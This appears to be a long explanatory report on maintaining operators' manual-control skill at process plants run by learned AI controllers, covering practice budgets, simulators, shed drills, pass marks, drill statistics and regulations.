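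An hour of practice costs $500 under any of these arrangements, before switching losses. A week with the controller off is cheapest in total because it requires the fewest switches, so Strobhar's objection to its cost applies even more to his own alternative. His point about timing is much stronger. One hour in every fourth shift gives each crew about as much practice as the week does, at a similar or somewhat higher cost, and keeps the gaps between sessions under two weeks. If experienced operators lose skill more slowly than Henry's students did, a site could space the sessions further apart and save money.

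An hour of manual control may be too short on a slow unit. In the steam example, the column took 10 minutes to begin responding and about another hour to approach its new temperature. An operator who made one move at the start of the session would hand the column back before seeing the full result. Two hours every few weeks might teach more on such a unit. An hour would allow about four rounds of adjustments at Yokkaichi, where operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes.

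Every operator also needs a share of these hours. If two operators in a crew take turns at the board, each gets half the figure in the table, and someone who returns from long leave may have had none. In an interview that Klostermann and colleagues quote, an operator at a chemical plant said it was up to supervisors to plan the staffing so that "everyone does everything regularly". A supervisor can log when each operator last ran the unit by hand and give the next session to the person who has gone longest without one.

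The $500 is an average, and some hours are worth much less. When low demand keeps the unit well below its limits, there is less to gain from using the controller and the operator has more room for error. Those are sensible hours for practice, but a site that practices only then will train its crews only for conditions in which a shed is easy to handle.

In an experiment Kluge describes, people learned a start-up procedure and then went three weeks without using it. One group came back twice during that time for 20 minutes of routine running. Kluge concluded that normal operation alone does not keep people ready for non-routine tasks. Running a steady unit by hand should maintain an operator's sense of its gains and delays, but it is unlikely to maintain the ability to start the unit up or recover it from an upset.

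A learned controller can make the sessions more useful. During the hour, it could keep calculating moves without making them or showing them to the operator. Afterwards, the operator could compare the two sets of moves and ask an engineer about the differences. The operator's moves and the unit's responses would also give engineers new data on how the process behaves. Nobody appears to have tried this as training. The controller's moves should not be treated as the correct answers, since a person may have good reason to make fewer moves.

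Even without switching losses, few managers will want to spend $350,000 to make a unit run worse. In Control Global, Rezabek doubted that many would order their staff to run a complex unit without model predictive control. But if a bad takeover caused an avoidable shutdown costing $1 million, an hour of manual practice in every shift would pay for itself by preventing one such shutdown about every three years, and an hour in every fourth shift by preventing one about every 11 years. Nobody knows whether either schedule would do so, because no plant has published such a comparison.

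### Practice that used to come by accident

At the older average APC uptimes of 77% and 86%, operators on the 8,400-hour unit would get between 1,176 and 1,932 hours of unplanned practice a year. Each crew would get about 235 to 386 of those hours, well above the 140 it would get from a deliberate hour of practice in every shift. With a learned controller at 99% uptime, each crew would get about 17 hours of unplanned practice a year.

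The Oil & Gas Journal article that gave those uptimes also reports that a quarter of APC installations failed within months of commissioning, and another 40% within about three years because nobody monitored or supported them adequately. Controllers were often switched off and recommissioned several times. Crews therefore ran the unit themselves for long stretches, sometimes with the sticky valves and faulty analysers that had caused the controller to fail. This was a very poor way to run an expensive control system, but it gave crews realistic training in manual control.

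The figures are averages from 2006, so even then some crews had almost no time without APC. Crews were also mostly practising choosing setpoints, but a learned controller that moves valves directly would leave them with a different job.

The money gained from higher uptime can pay for the manual practice that operators used to get when the old controller failed. Raising uptime from 86% to 99% gives the unit 1,092 more hours under the controller, worth $546,000 at $500 an hour. A company that spent $350,000 of this on an hour of manual operation in every shift would still be $196,000 better off than with the less reliable controller, and slightly better off after switching losses. A project team that counts the whole $546,000 as profit leaves out the cost of replacing the lost practice.

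### What a simulator can rehearse

A simulator lets operators practise events that nobody would cause on a real unit, and make mistakes as they learn. In Chemical Processing's *Master 5 Critical Guidelines for Effective Operator Training* (2026), Strobhar points out that an operator who spends an hour running a whole simulated unit may face the critical decision only once. A trainer who starts each run just before that decision can fit in four or five attempts. He wants operators to repeat the decision until the right response is automatic, even under stress.

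He also advises trainers to vary the conditions that vary in the plant. Operators who always practise a compressor trip at full production may respond wrongly at half rates, and a spare pump that is always available in training may be out for maintenance during a real trip. Trainers could also vary a learned controller's last moves before it sheds and the number of loops that drop to manual with it.

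Drills that cover a whole emergency can hide a failure at the critical step. In Chemical Processing's *Operator Training*, Strobhar describes two incidents in which a plant was losing steam. In each, the boiler operator had to cut the boilers off from the rest of the complex in time to keep them running for the restart. Both operators acted too late, all the boilers tripped, and the sites had to bring in a portable boiler to start again. In a simulator, a trainer might have passed either operator for getting most of the response right.

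Strobhar's remedy is a part-task trainer, a small simulation of one decision and the variables around it. It need not be fully interactive, because it is meant only for practising the decision. After a learned controller sheds, the operator might have to work out which loops nobody is controlling, or decide whether to make a holding move immediately. An operator could practise dozens of such cases in an hour. But operators cannot learn from a still picture to wait for a column to respond, so developing a feel for the process requires a simulation that changes over time.

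The choice also affects the budget. Strobhar describes a company that set aside $500,000 for a simulator, then learned from vendors that simulating the full plant would cost two or three times as much. It cut the project back to a critical section, which was still too expensive, and then to a section so unimportant that the operations staff lost interest. Management spent the money anyway. The operators turned out to need training on a single decision, whether to let an automatic system divert feed away from a reactor. There were four cases, since the diversion could be necessary or not and the operator could agree with it or not. Strobhar says a part-task trainer would have cost a fraction as much.

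A full simulator can still be good value if crews use it enough. Suppose one costs $1.25 million, lasts ten years, and needs another $75,000 a year for upkeep and an instructor. That comes to $200,000 a year, which matches the real unit's $500 an hour if the crews use it for 400 hours a year, or 80 hours each. With more use, the simulator is cheaper per hour, although the company also has to pay someone to cover the board during training. At $500 an hour, a simulator session with four or five critical attempts an hour costs $100 to $125 per attempt, whereas an hour of running the real unit by hand would seldom include even one.

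A company that built a simulator to train its learned controller, as Yokogawa and ENEOS did, may already own much of what it needs to drill operators in manual control. But if the simulator misrepresents how the unit behaves on very hot days, the controller will have learned the wrong behaviour and may hand control back to the operators on such a day. Operators who trained on the same simulator will have learned the same mistake, so their drills would be least accurate for the conditions in which they have to take over.

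Models also go out of date. Oil & Gas Journal lists fouled heat exchangers and changes in production rate among the reasons an APC model becomes inadequate, and Boder has seen models drift because a unit was running at a different feed rate than when engineers identified them. Both sources discuss controller models, but a training simulator represents the same ageing equipment. Engineers can check the simulator by replaying a recent disturbance and comparing the simulated response with the recorded one. If the real column took 15 minutes to respond and the simulated one takes 10, operators are learning to expect a response too soon.

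No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge concluded that training should focus on general strategies rather than specific responses. She proposed drills on rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. For example, a crew could practise finding the uncontrolled loops and steadying the most dangerous level in drills whose causes they haven't studied.

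Some evidence from the chemical industry suggests that short simulated refreshers help. Vogel and colleagues gave 24 trainee chemical technicians a virtual-reality refresher on emergency tasks and measured their performance three times. The trainees made fewer errors and responded faster. In a second study, 45 people attended three game-like workplace sessions on team coordination and used those skills more afterwards. Both groups were small, and neither study involved running a continuous process by hand, but the participants were industry staff and trainees, who are closer to board operators than engineering students are.

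According to JPT's *Scenario-Based Virtual Plant Training Assures Emergency-Response Competence*, periodic drills often emphasise being aware of the procedure and following it, and give little objective assurance that people can respond under realistic conditions.

### Decisions on a tablet

Short decision exercises need no simulator. In ShadowBox, a technique that grew out of research for DARPA, the US military's research agency, a trainee follows a developing situation that stops at key points. The trainee ranks possible actions, goals or pieces of information, then compares the ranking with one that experts made earlier. *DOD ShadowBox Technique Improves Console Operator Skills* (Chemical Processing, 2014) describes a pilot for board operators, funded by the Center for Operator Performance. Novices worked through screenshots of a plant event on a tablet, answered questions and read explanations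 of the answers.

Joseph Borders and Gary Klein then tested the method on a detailed ethylene-plant simulator. According to Chemical Processing's *Military Training Technique Improves Operator Performance* (2015), operators who had used ShadowBox completed the scenarios faster and were 26% better at identifying the root cause. The headline describes this as a 26% improvement in performance generally, which is broader than the result supports. The article doesn't give the number of operators or make clear whether the 26% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If operators had previously found the cause half the time, the new figure would be 63% on the first reading and 76% on the second.

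The result is still encouraging, because diagnosis is a large part of a takeover and ShadowBox is cheap. Before veteran operators retire, it also records some of what they know. Borders and Klein planned to train operators on one unit and test them on a similar one to see how much of the benefit carries over. ShadowBox probably does little to teach the timing of moves, since trainees rank options and never have to wait for a temperature to rise.

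Strobhar mentioned that the center planned to study an even lighter option, sending operators a short video or a challenging question while APC is running the unit. A question such as "if steam rises by one tonne an hour now, what will the temperature be in 30 minutes?" would at least exercise operators' memory of how much and how quickly the process responds. The wastewater experiments suggest some caution, because people who only rehearsed the start-up lost much of their ability to perform it. However, the size and delay of a response are facts an operator can recall, so questions may work better for these than for a long sequence of actions.

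### Displays that keep the operator following

A display is the only one of these methods that works throughout the shift. Strobhar told Chemical Processing that the graphics for APC tend to be very poor because their designers had engineers in mind. The center hoped to design screens that would help operators keep some of their skill while APC is on, but he had no results to report.

A screen that forecasts the effect of each move, as suggested for spotting faults, could also help operators keep their feel for the process. On the steam column, it might show that the controller has added half a tonne an hour, and that the temperature should begin to rise in 10 minutes and end up 1 °C higher. An operator who saw this many times a day would have a good chance of remembering the gain and the delay. Hiding the forecast until the operator had made a guess would probably teach more, but it would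 also be more annoying. Operators may still learn only about the conditions in which the controller usually keeps the plant, like the people in Umbers's review who studied an automatic controller's records and then struggled in states it had not passed through.

Some displays help people perform without maintaining their skill. Kluge and Frank tested a tool that draws the operator's eye to the next step in a start-up and says what to do, such as switching on a heater and confirming. Kluge thinks it can partly make up for lost readiness after a period without practice. However, the tool needs a known procedure, and there may not be one when the controller sheds to manual during an upset. Engineers should also make sure that any such aid keeps working if the learned controller's server fails.

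### Choosing a mix

The table compares the methods for the constructed unit.

| Method | Mainly keeps up | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the real unit | Gains, timing and confidence in ordinary conditions | $500 an hour plus switching losses | No trial; routine running did not maintain start-up skill |
| Simulator drills | Takeovers, start-ups and rare faults | About $200,000 a year for a full simulator; much less for one decision | Good for students over two weeks; small trials in industry |
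| Mental rehearsal | Memory of the steps | Staff time | Weaker than practice; almost no use on the contingent task |
| Knowledge tests | Facts and procedures | Staff time | Kept knowledge better than performance |
| Decision exercises | Diagnosis and priorities | Staff time and experts' time to write them | 26% better root-cause identification, number of operators unknown |
| Displays | Possibly gains, delays and the current state of the unit | Engineering work, then little | Guidance can partly replace a forgotten start-up; no test of retained skill |

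For this unit, a reasonable starting point would be an hour of manual control in every fourth shift and a monthly practice session on two or three critical decisions, including how to respond to a shed during an upset. The monthly interval is a guess. It is too long if operators do badly at the start of each session and well by the end. If they do well from the start for several months in a row, the site can try a longer interval.

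Operators who have never run the unit by hand need initial training before refreshers can help them. A refresher restores skill that people once had, and everyone whose results Frank and Kluge analysed had already completed a successful start-up during training. For initial training, the Bochum group advises giving plenty of feedback, which it says helps people both learn a complex skill and keep it (Ruhr University Bochum, 2022). A newcomer may need weeks of supervised manual running before monthly refreshers are useful, and the company should include those weeks, at $500 an hour, in the controller's budget from the beginning.

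## Testing whether operators are ready before granting more authority

A company can pay for plenty of practice and still not know whether its operators could run the unit without the controller. In a staged rollout, the project team reviews each stage before it gives the controller more authority, but these reviews have a serious weakness as a test of operators. They take place during commissioning, when operators have recently run the unit by hand and engineers are on site to help. The operators' manual skill is probably better then than it will ever be again. Skill fade and most staff turnover come later, once the controller has closed-loop authority and the stage reviews are over.

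The six-month advisory stage at Yokkaichi was generous, but even if every operator had passed an ENEOS test in its last week, that would be poor evidence of who could run the two valves now, more than four years later.

A site can correct this by returning the controller to the advisory stage if the unit's operators haven't passed a takeover test within a set period, and keeping it there until they do. Production managers then have a reason to release operators for testing, since they lose savings while the controller is only advising.

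### When to test

The first test should come before the advisory stage, while operators still make every move themselves. Without that baseline, a site that gets poor results two years later can't tell whether its operators have lost a skill or the unit was always hard to run by hand. The refineries that blamed APC for eroding skill had the same problem.

*Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) describes a similar sequence for changes in control-room staffing. Brabazon and Conlin wrote it for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, which had seen chemical sites cutting their operating teams. The company first assesses its present arrangements, then assesses the proposed change and modifies the plan until it rates at least as well as the present arrangements. Within six months of making the change,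 the company assesses the arrangements again. Six months is too long to wait for a first check on manual skill, given that the students at Lamar lost half their accuracy in two weeks.

| When | Who | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advisory stage | Every operator | Baseline, while everyone still runs the unit by hand |
| Before closed loop | Every operator | Months of accepting recommendations may already have cost some skill |
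| 2 to 4 weeks into closed loop | Half the operators | Early fade |
| 3 months | Every operator | Slower fade; a first test for the other half |
| 6 months, then twice a year | Every operator | Keeps the controller's authority current |
| Before working the board alone | Every new operator | A newcomer may never have learned manual control |
| After long leave, a major retraining of the controller or a change in operating range | Everyone affected | The last result may no longer apply |

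These intervals are a judgement, and a site can adjust them using its own results. Every test is also practice, so operators tested after two weeks will probably do better at three months than they would have otherwise. If the site leaves half the operators untested until three months, it can estimate roughly how skill fades without a refresher.

Newcomers have no baseline, so the site has to judge them against a fixed pass mark. It should also report their results separately, because if 20 veterans do well and five newcomers do badly, the average will look acceptable until the veterans retire.

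### Running a shed drill

In a shed drill on a simulator, the operator starts by supervising the learned controller as on an ordinary shift. After a while the trainer sheds the controller, and the operator has to notice, find out which loops nobody is controlling, steady the unit and work out the cause. The drill ends when the unit has been stable for longer than its dead time and main response, or when it trips.

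Scenario choice matters because almost any crew can pass if the unit is calm and the shed alarm is loud. Brabazon and Conlin insist on including the worst cases for both consequences and operators' workload. They also want assessors to specify where everyone is at the start, and to consider nights and weekends if fewer people are on site then. For a learned controller, a reasonable minimum would be a quiet shed during steady running, a shed during an upset, and the loss of a server that runs several controllers.

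Full scenarios are hard to score because operators can reach a good result in many ways. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF)* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) describes nuclear simulator experiments in which, to deal with this, a member of the research team played the senior operator. This kept the scenarios much more alike. In a shed drill, the trainer can play the shift supervisor and the field operator from a script. Otherwise one operator may get a hint over the radio that another doesn't.

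The same experiments, which used university students, found detection harder than checking or carrying out a response. Trainers should therefore time detection separately. They can measure it properly only if the operator doesn't know when the shed is coming, and even then an operator in a simulator expects something to go wrong. A long quiet period or a few uneventful sessions would reduce that expectation a little.

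A drill on the real unit shows whether the alarms, displays and valves work as they do on the simulator. Site staff first pick a time without maintenance or feed changes, agree on the temperature, pressure or level at which the supervisor will stop the drill, and move the unit away from its limits. An engineer then switches the controller off, leaving the interlocks on throughout, and someone who isn't taking part watches the unit.

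An unannounced live drill is a better test of whether operators notice a problem, but it carries more risk. A compromise is to tell crews the month of the drill but not the day. The shift supervisor knows the time and can cancel. In keeping with Bainbridge's advice, trainers should never fake a reading on a running unit.

Operators need individual tests as well as crew drills. In the interview with Chemical Processing, Strobhar recalled an operator who told him that APC makes good operators better and bad operators worse. If learned controllers have the same effect, they will widen the gap between operators, and a crew drill can hide that gap because the strongest person tends to take the console. Crew drills are still necessary to prepare for a mass failure, which no operator can handle alone.

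### Pass marks from the unit's own margins

A pass mark should depend on how much time the unit allows, whatever the crews' average happens to be. Take the drum from the takeover example. It trips after losing 6 m³, and it loses 0.4 m³ a minute until the operator makes a holding move, then 0.2 m³ a minute. If the operator makes the holding move at minute *h*, the drum trips at minute

*h* + (6 − 0.4*h*) ÷ 0.2 = 30 − *h*.

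Suppose the operator increases the flow from upstream at minute *c*. The extra liquid takes 5 minutes to arrive, so it comes in time if

*c* + 5 ≤ 30 − *h*, which means *c* + *h* ≤ 25.

People will probably be slower in a real takeover than in a drill. Doubling both of their times, as in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's illustration, gives

2*c* + 5 ≤ 30 − 2*h*, which means *c* + *h* ≤ 12.5.

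An operator who makes the holding move at 3.5 minutes and increases the flow at 9 minutes just meets this limit. The drum loses 1.4 m³ before the holding move and another 2.1 m³ before the extra liquid arrives, for a total of 3.5 m³, or 17.5% of its 20 m³ volume.

| Measure | Pass mark for the drum |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | 1 minute, to leave 2.5 for finding the uncontrolled loops and making the holding move |
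| Time to first correct move | Holding move within 3.5 minutes |
| Time to correct the cause of the fall | Upstream flow increased within 9 minutes |
| Excursion size | Level falls by no more than 17.5% of the drum's volume |
| Trips | None |
| Diagnosis | Names every uncontrolled loop before the drill ends, and gives a likely cause of the shed |

The crew in the takeover example would pass narrowly with the improved displays, taking 3.5 minutes for the holding move and 8.5 minutes for the flow. It would fail badly with the original displays, taking 7 and 15 minutes.

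If an operator decides that the unit cannot be saved and shuts it down in good time, the trainer should count that as a pass, provided the decision was sound. Counting every shutdown as a failure would teach operators to wait too long before shutting down.

The baseline helps the site interpret a pass. An operator who increases the flow after 8.5 minutes passes, but if the same operator's time before the rollout was 5 minutes, the site has good reason to offer practice before the next test.

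### What a clean run of drills proves

Suppose operators complete 20 drills without a failure. If the true chance of failing a drill is *p*, and the drills are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 20 drills, *p* is 13.9%. The results rule out a failure rate above about 14%, but operators who fail one takeover in eight could still have produced them. To rule out rates above 5%, the site needs

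*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4,

or 59 drills without a failure. A handy approximation is 3 ÷ *n*, which gives 15% for 20 drills and 5.1% for 59.

| Drills, all successful | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | Above 45% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 20 | Above 14% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |

Brabazon and Conlin tell assessors to consider what failure rate they can tolerate, such as 1 in 5, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Demonstrating a rate of 1 in 5 would take 14 drills without a failure, and demonstrating 1 in 10,000 would take almost 30,000. They also warn that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or lower is exceptional on a complex task. If safety depends on a takeover succeeding more than 99% of the time, drills can't establish that it will, and the site also needs automatic protection.

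If a site requires a perfect record over 59 drills, operators who fail only 1% of the time would still have a 45% chance of not passing. The site could decide in advance to allow one failure, but it would then need 93 drills to rule out the same 5% failure rate.

All these figures depend on each drill being an independent trial, but drills with the same crews aren't independent. A crew that misunderstands the valve modes is likely to do so in every drill, and a good crew is likely to keep succeeding. Crews also learn from each drill and tell one another about the scenarios.

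A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It divides the number of drills by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of drills per crew and *r* measures how alike one crew's results are, from 0 to 1. If five crews do four drills each and *r* is 0.5, the 20 drills are worth

20 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8

independent ones. Eight clean drills rule out only failure rates above 31%. Tripling the number to 60, with the same five crews doing 12 each, lowers that to about 28%. The value of *r* is invented, but for any value well above zero, a site soon learns more by testing different people than by testing the same ones again.

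This calculation treats the five crews as a sample of all crews that will ever run the unit. If only today's crews matter, testing all of them removes part of the uncertainty, though turnover gradually brings it back. The most informative results come from every operator's first attempt at a scenario they haven't seen. If 25 operators each made one such attempt and none failed, that would rule out failure rates above about 11%.

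A site can learn more from operators' completion times than from pass/fail results. Suppose ten operators repeat a drill after three months, and the changes in their times have a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the average change extends about 1.4 minutes either side of the estimate. An average slowdown of 2 minutes would therefore be distinguishable from no change, even if all ten operators passed the drill on both occasions. A rare disastrous mistake may not show in average times, so the site needs pass/fail results too.

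### When operators fail

Before anyone takes the test, a site should decide what it will do if operators fail. Otherwise the decision falls to people who have already promised head office the savings. The best guide to choosing a response is the record of how long operators took at each step. If they notice the problem late but then do everything well, they need a clearer alarm more than they need training.

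If two operators fail and the rest pass, the obvious remedy is more practice, since a few simulator sessions cost very little compared with the profit from using the controller. But if most operators still fail after months of practice, the unit probably doesn't give a person enough time to respond, and the site has to change something other than the amount of practice.

The site can reduce the controller's authority by returning it to the advisory stage, but this restores skill only if operators work out their own moves before they look at the recommendation. The site can also leave the controller in closed loop with tighter limits. For example, keeping the drum fuller by 10% of its volume would raise the limit on *c* + *h* from 12.5 minutes to 17.5. More operators would then pass, but the site would give up some of the controller's savings or some room for surges.

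Adding staff can help if two people can divide the work and the second can reach the board in time. Brabazon and Conlin's assessment covers this, as well as what happens if an operator is away from the control room. They stress that a site that fails the assessment doesn't necessarily have to hire, since it may be able to redistribute tasks, change procedures or improve the controls.

An automatic safe park can handle most of the urgent tasks, as it did for the ethylene operators. The site then has to test whether the safe park works from many starting conditions and whether operators can bring the unit back from the holding state.

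The most drastic choice is to shut the unit down whenever the controller sheds. If the controller is worth $4.2 million a year, as in the practice budget, and each shutdown costs $1 million, five sheds a year would cost more than that. This choice therefore suits units that are cheap to stop and controllers that rarely shed. It also exposes people to more shutdowns and start-ups, when process accidents are most common.

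### What the rules require in late 2026

*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, issued by OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, is the main American rule on training operators at hazardous plants. It covers processes that hold more than specified amounts of dangerous substances. Employers must train operators before they run a process, including in emergency operations and shutdown, and repeat the training at least every three years. They must consult operators about how often to repeat it, and record how they verified that each person understood it. The rule does not require operators to demonstrate manual control, and a written test could satisfy the verification requirement.

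The rule's provisions on managing change are more useful to a planner. Before changing the technology, equipment or procedures of a covered process, an employer must consider the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety, update the procedures, and train the operators whose tasks will change. Introducing a learned controller would almost certainly count as a change. Moving from the advisory stage to closed-loop control should also count, even if the software stays the same, because it changes the operator's tasks. Whether retraining the controller counts is less clear, since the rule exempts replacements that meet the original design specification. A site should decide in advance which retrainings need a review.

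*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, a February 2026 proposal from the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), would amend the agency's own rule on preventing chemical accidents, including its provisions on employee participation. According to the federal Unified Agenda, one aim is to bring the rule back into line with OSHA's, so the amendments seem unlikely to add a test of manual skill.

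British law mostly sets objectives and leaves employers to decide how to meet them, and HSE regulates workplace AI under that existing law. HSE's *Competence assessment for the hazardous industries* rejects "untested assumptions about staff competence" at major-hazard sites. In its guidance, HSE asks for competence standards, assessment and reassessment, linked to safety-critical tasks. If a site's safety depends on manual takeover, this guidance comes much closer than the American rule to requiring a shed drill. HSE's toolkit for inspectors adds that training for upsets and emergencies may need to be more rigorous than training for daily work because these events are less frequent.

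HSE's *Human factors* page on staffing levels calls Brabazon and Conlin's method essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change. One of the method's training grades requires anyone who covers the board to spend a minimum time there each month. When a learned controller runs the plant, an operator could meet that requirement without moving a valve, so a site should count hours of manual control separately. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004), a guide to using the method, added a set of grades for automated plants, along with questions for operators and managers.

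According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors*, HSE's 2025 report listed over-reliance and deskilling among the risks of AI. HSE has also studied AI in process safety at major-hazard sites and plans further work on regulation, guidance and standards in 2026/27.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated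 October 2026). Most of the technical standards that would help companies comply are still in development.

Article 14 may not apply to many learned controllers even then. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but doesn't list chemical production. A controller that saves steam on a distillation column is probably outside it, unless the controller is also a safety component of a regulated product. A company should get legal advice for each use. Where the article does apply, it requires that somebody can stop the AI, but doesn't require that anyone can run the plant afterwards.

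In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it reduces harm. They name three ways it can do so, each more demanding than the last. People can take over when the AI fails, catch its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. At a process board, though, taking over may well be the hardest of the three, because an operator who spots an error and stops the controller then has to take over.

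Aviation does more to maintain manual skill. US airline pilots generally need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to fly passengers in a given type of aircraft, whereas OSHA allows up to three years between refresher training sessions. Since 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration has also encouraged airlines, without requiring it, to give pilots chances to fly by hand when workload is low. A process company could similarly require each operator to have completed a minimum number of recent manual sessions and encourage more on quiet shifts.

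### Whether manual fallback should be compulsory

None of these process-safety rules explicitly requires a crew to show that it can run a unit without its learned controller, and people disagree about whether any rule should. Strobhar told Chemical Processing that some batch plants, which make products in separate lots, have such complex automation that they accept they "can't run in manual anymore" and stop if it fails. He thought large continuous processes probably could not do this, and that each company had to decide how much loss of skill it could accept.

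There are good arguments against requiring operators to be able to run the unit by hand. A unit that can stop safely by itself doesn't need an operator with that skill, and the company could spend the training money on better interlocks or a more reliable controller. Manual practice on the live unit wastes energy and carries some risk. A crew that is out of practice may do more harm by trying to save a unit than by shutting it down promptly, and at Toledo people kept a crude tower running for hours when they could have shut it down. Some future controllers may run processes that no person could control by hand, and a strict requirement would rule them out even if they were safer overall.

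On the other side, defaulting to a shutdown can do harm, and losses of automation can last for weeks, as Norsk Hydro found. The most persuasive argument is that operators who can run the unit themselves can switch off a controller that is behaving oddly, before anything has clearly failed, at little cost. If the only alternative is a $1 million shutdown, they will be very reluctant to switch it off, even if they have the authority to.

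A 2026 proposal would require a plant to show that its staff can run an AI-assisted petrochemical unit for 72 hours without the AI, under stress and within agreed limits. The plant would define what triggers the switch to manual control and who may order it. It would also set a target time for reaching stable manual control, such as 30 minutes, and record how many staff had taken part in drills. After an outage, the AI would first return as an adviser, while people ran the unit and compared their decisions with its recommendations. The proposal illustrates the need for these measures with an imagined outage on a distillation column and includes no data from real plants.

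Unlike a short drill, the 72-hour test spans six 12-hour shifts, so one good crew can't pass it for everyone. On the unit in the practice budget, it would cost $36,000 in lost earnings. But a crew could meet the 30-minute target and still let the drum trip, which takes only 15 minutes. For a large, slow storage system, 30 minutes might be needlessly strict. Any such rule should set its times to suit the unit, as with the pass marks.

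It would be better to require each site to choose between manual fallback and an automatic route to a safe state than to require manual fallback everywhere. Each site would have to prove that its choice works before the controller gets closed-loop authority, and again at intervals afterwards. Large continuous units would mostly need manual fallback, since stopping them is costly and hazardous. A batch plant could choose the automatic route, but its operators would still need drills in recognising a shutdown that has stopped halfway, with one valve still open, and finishing it by hand.
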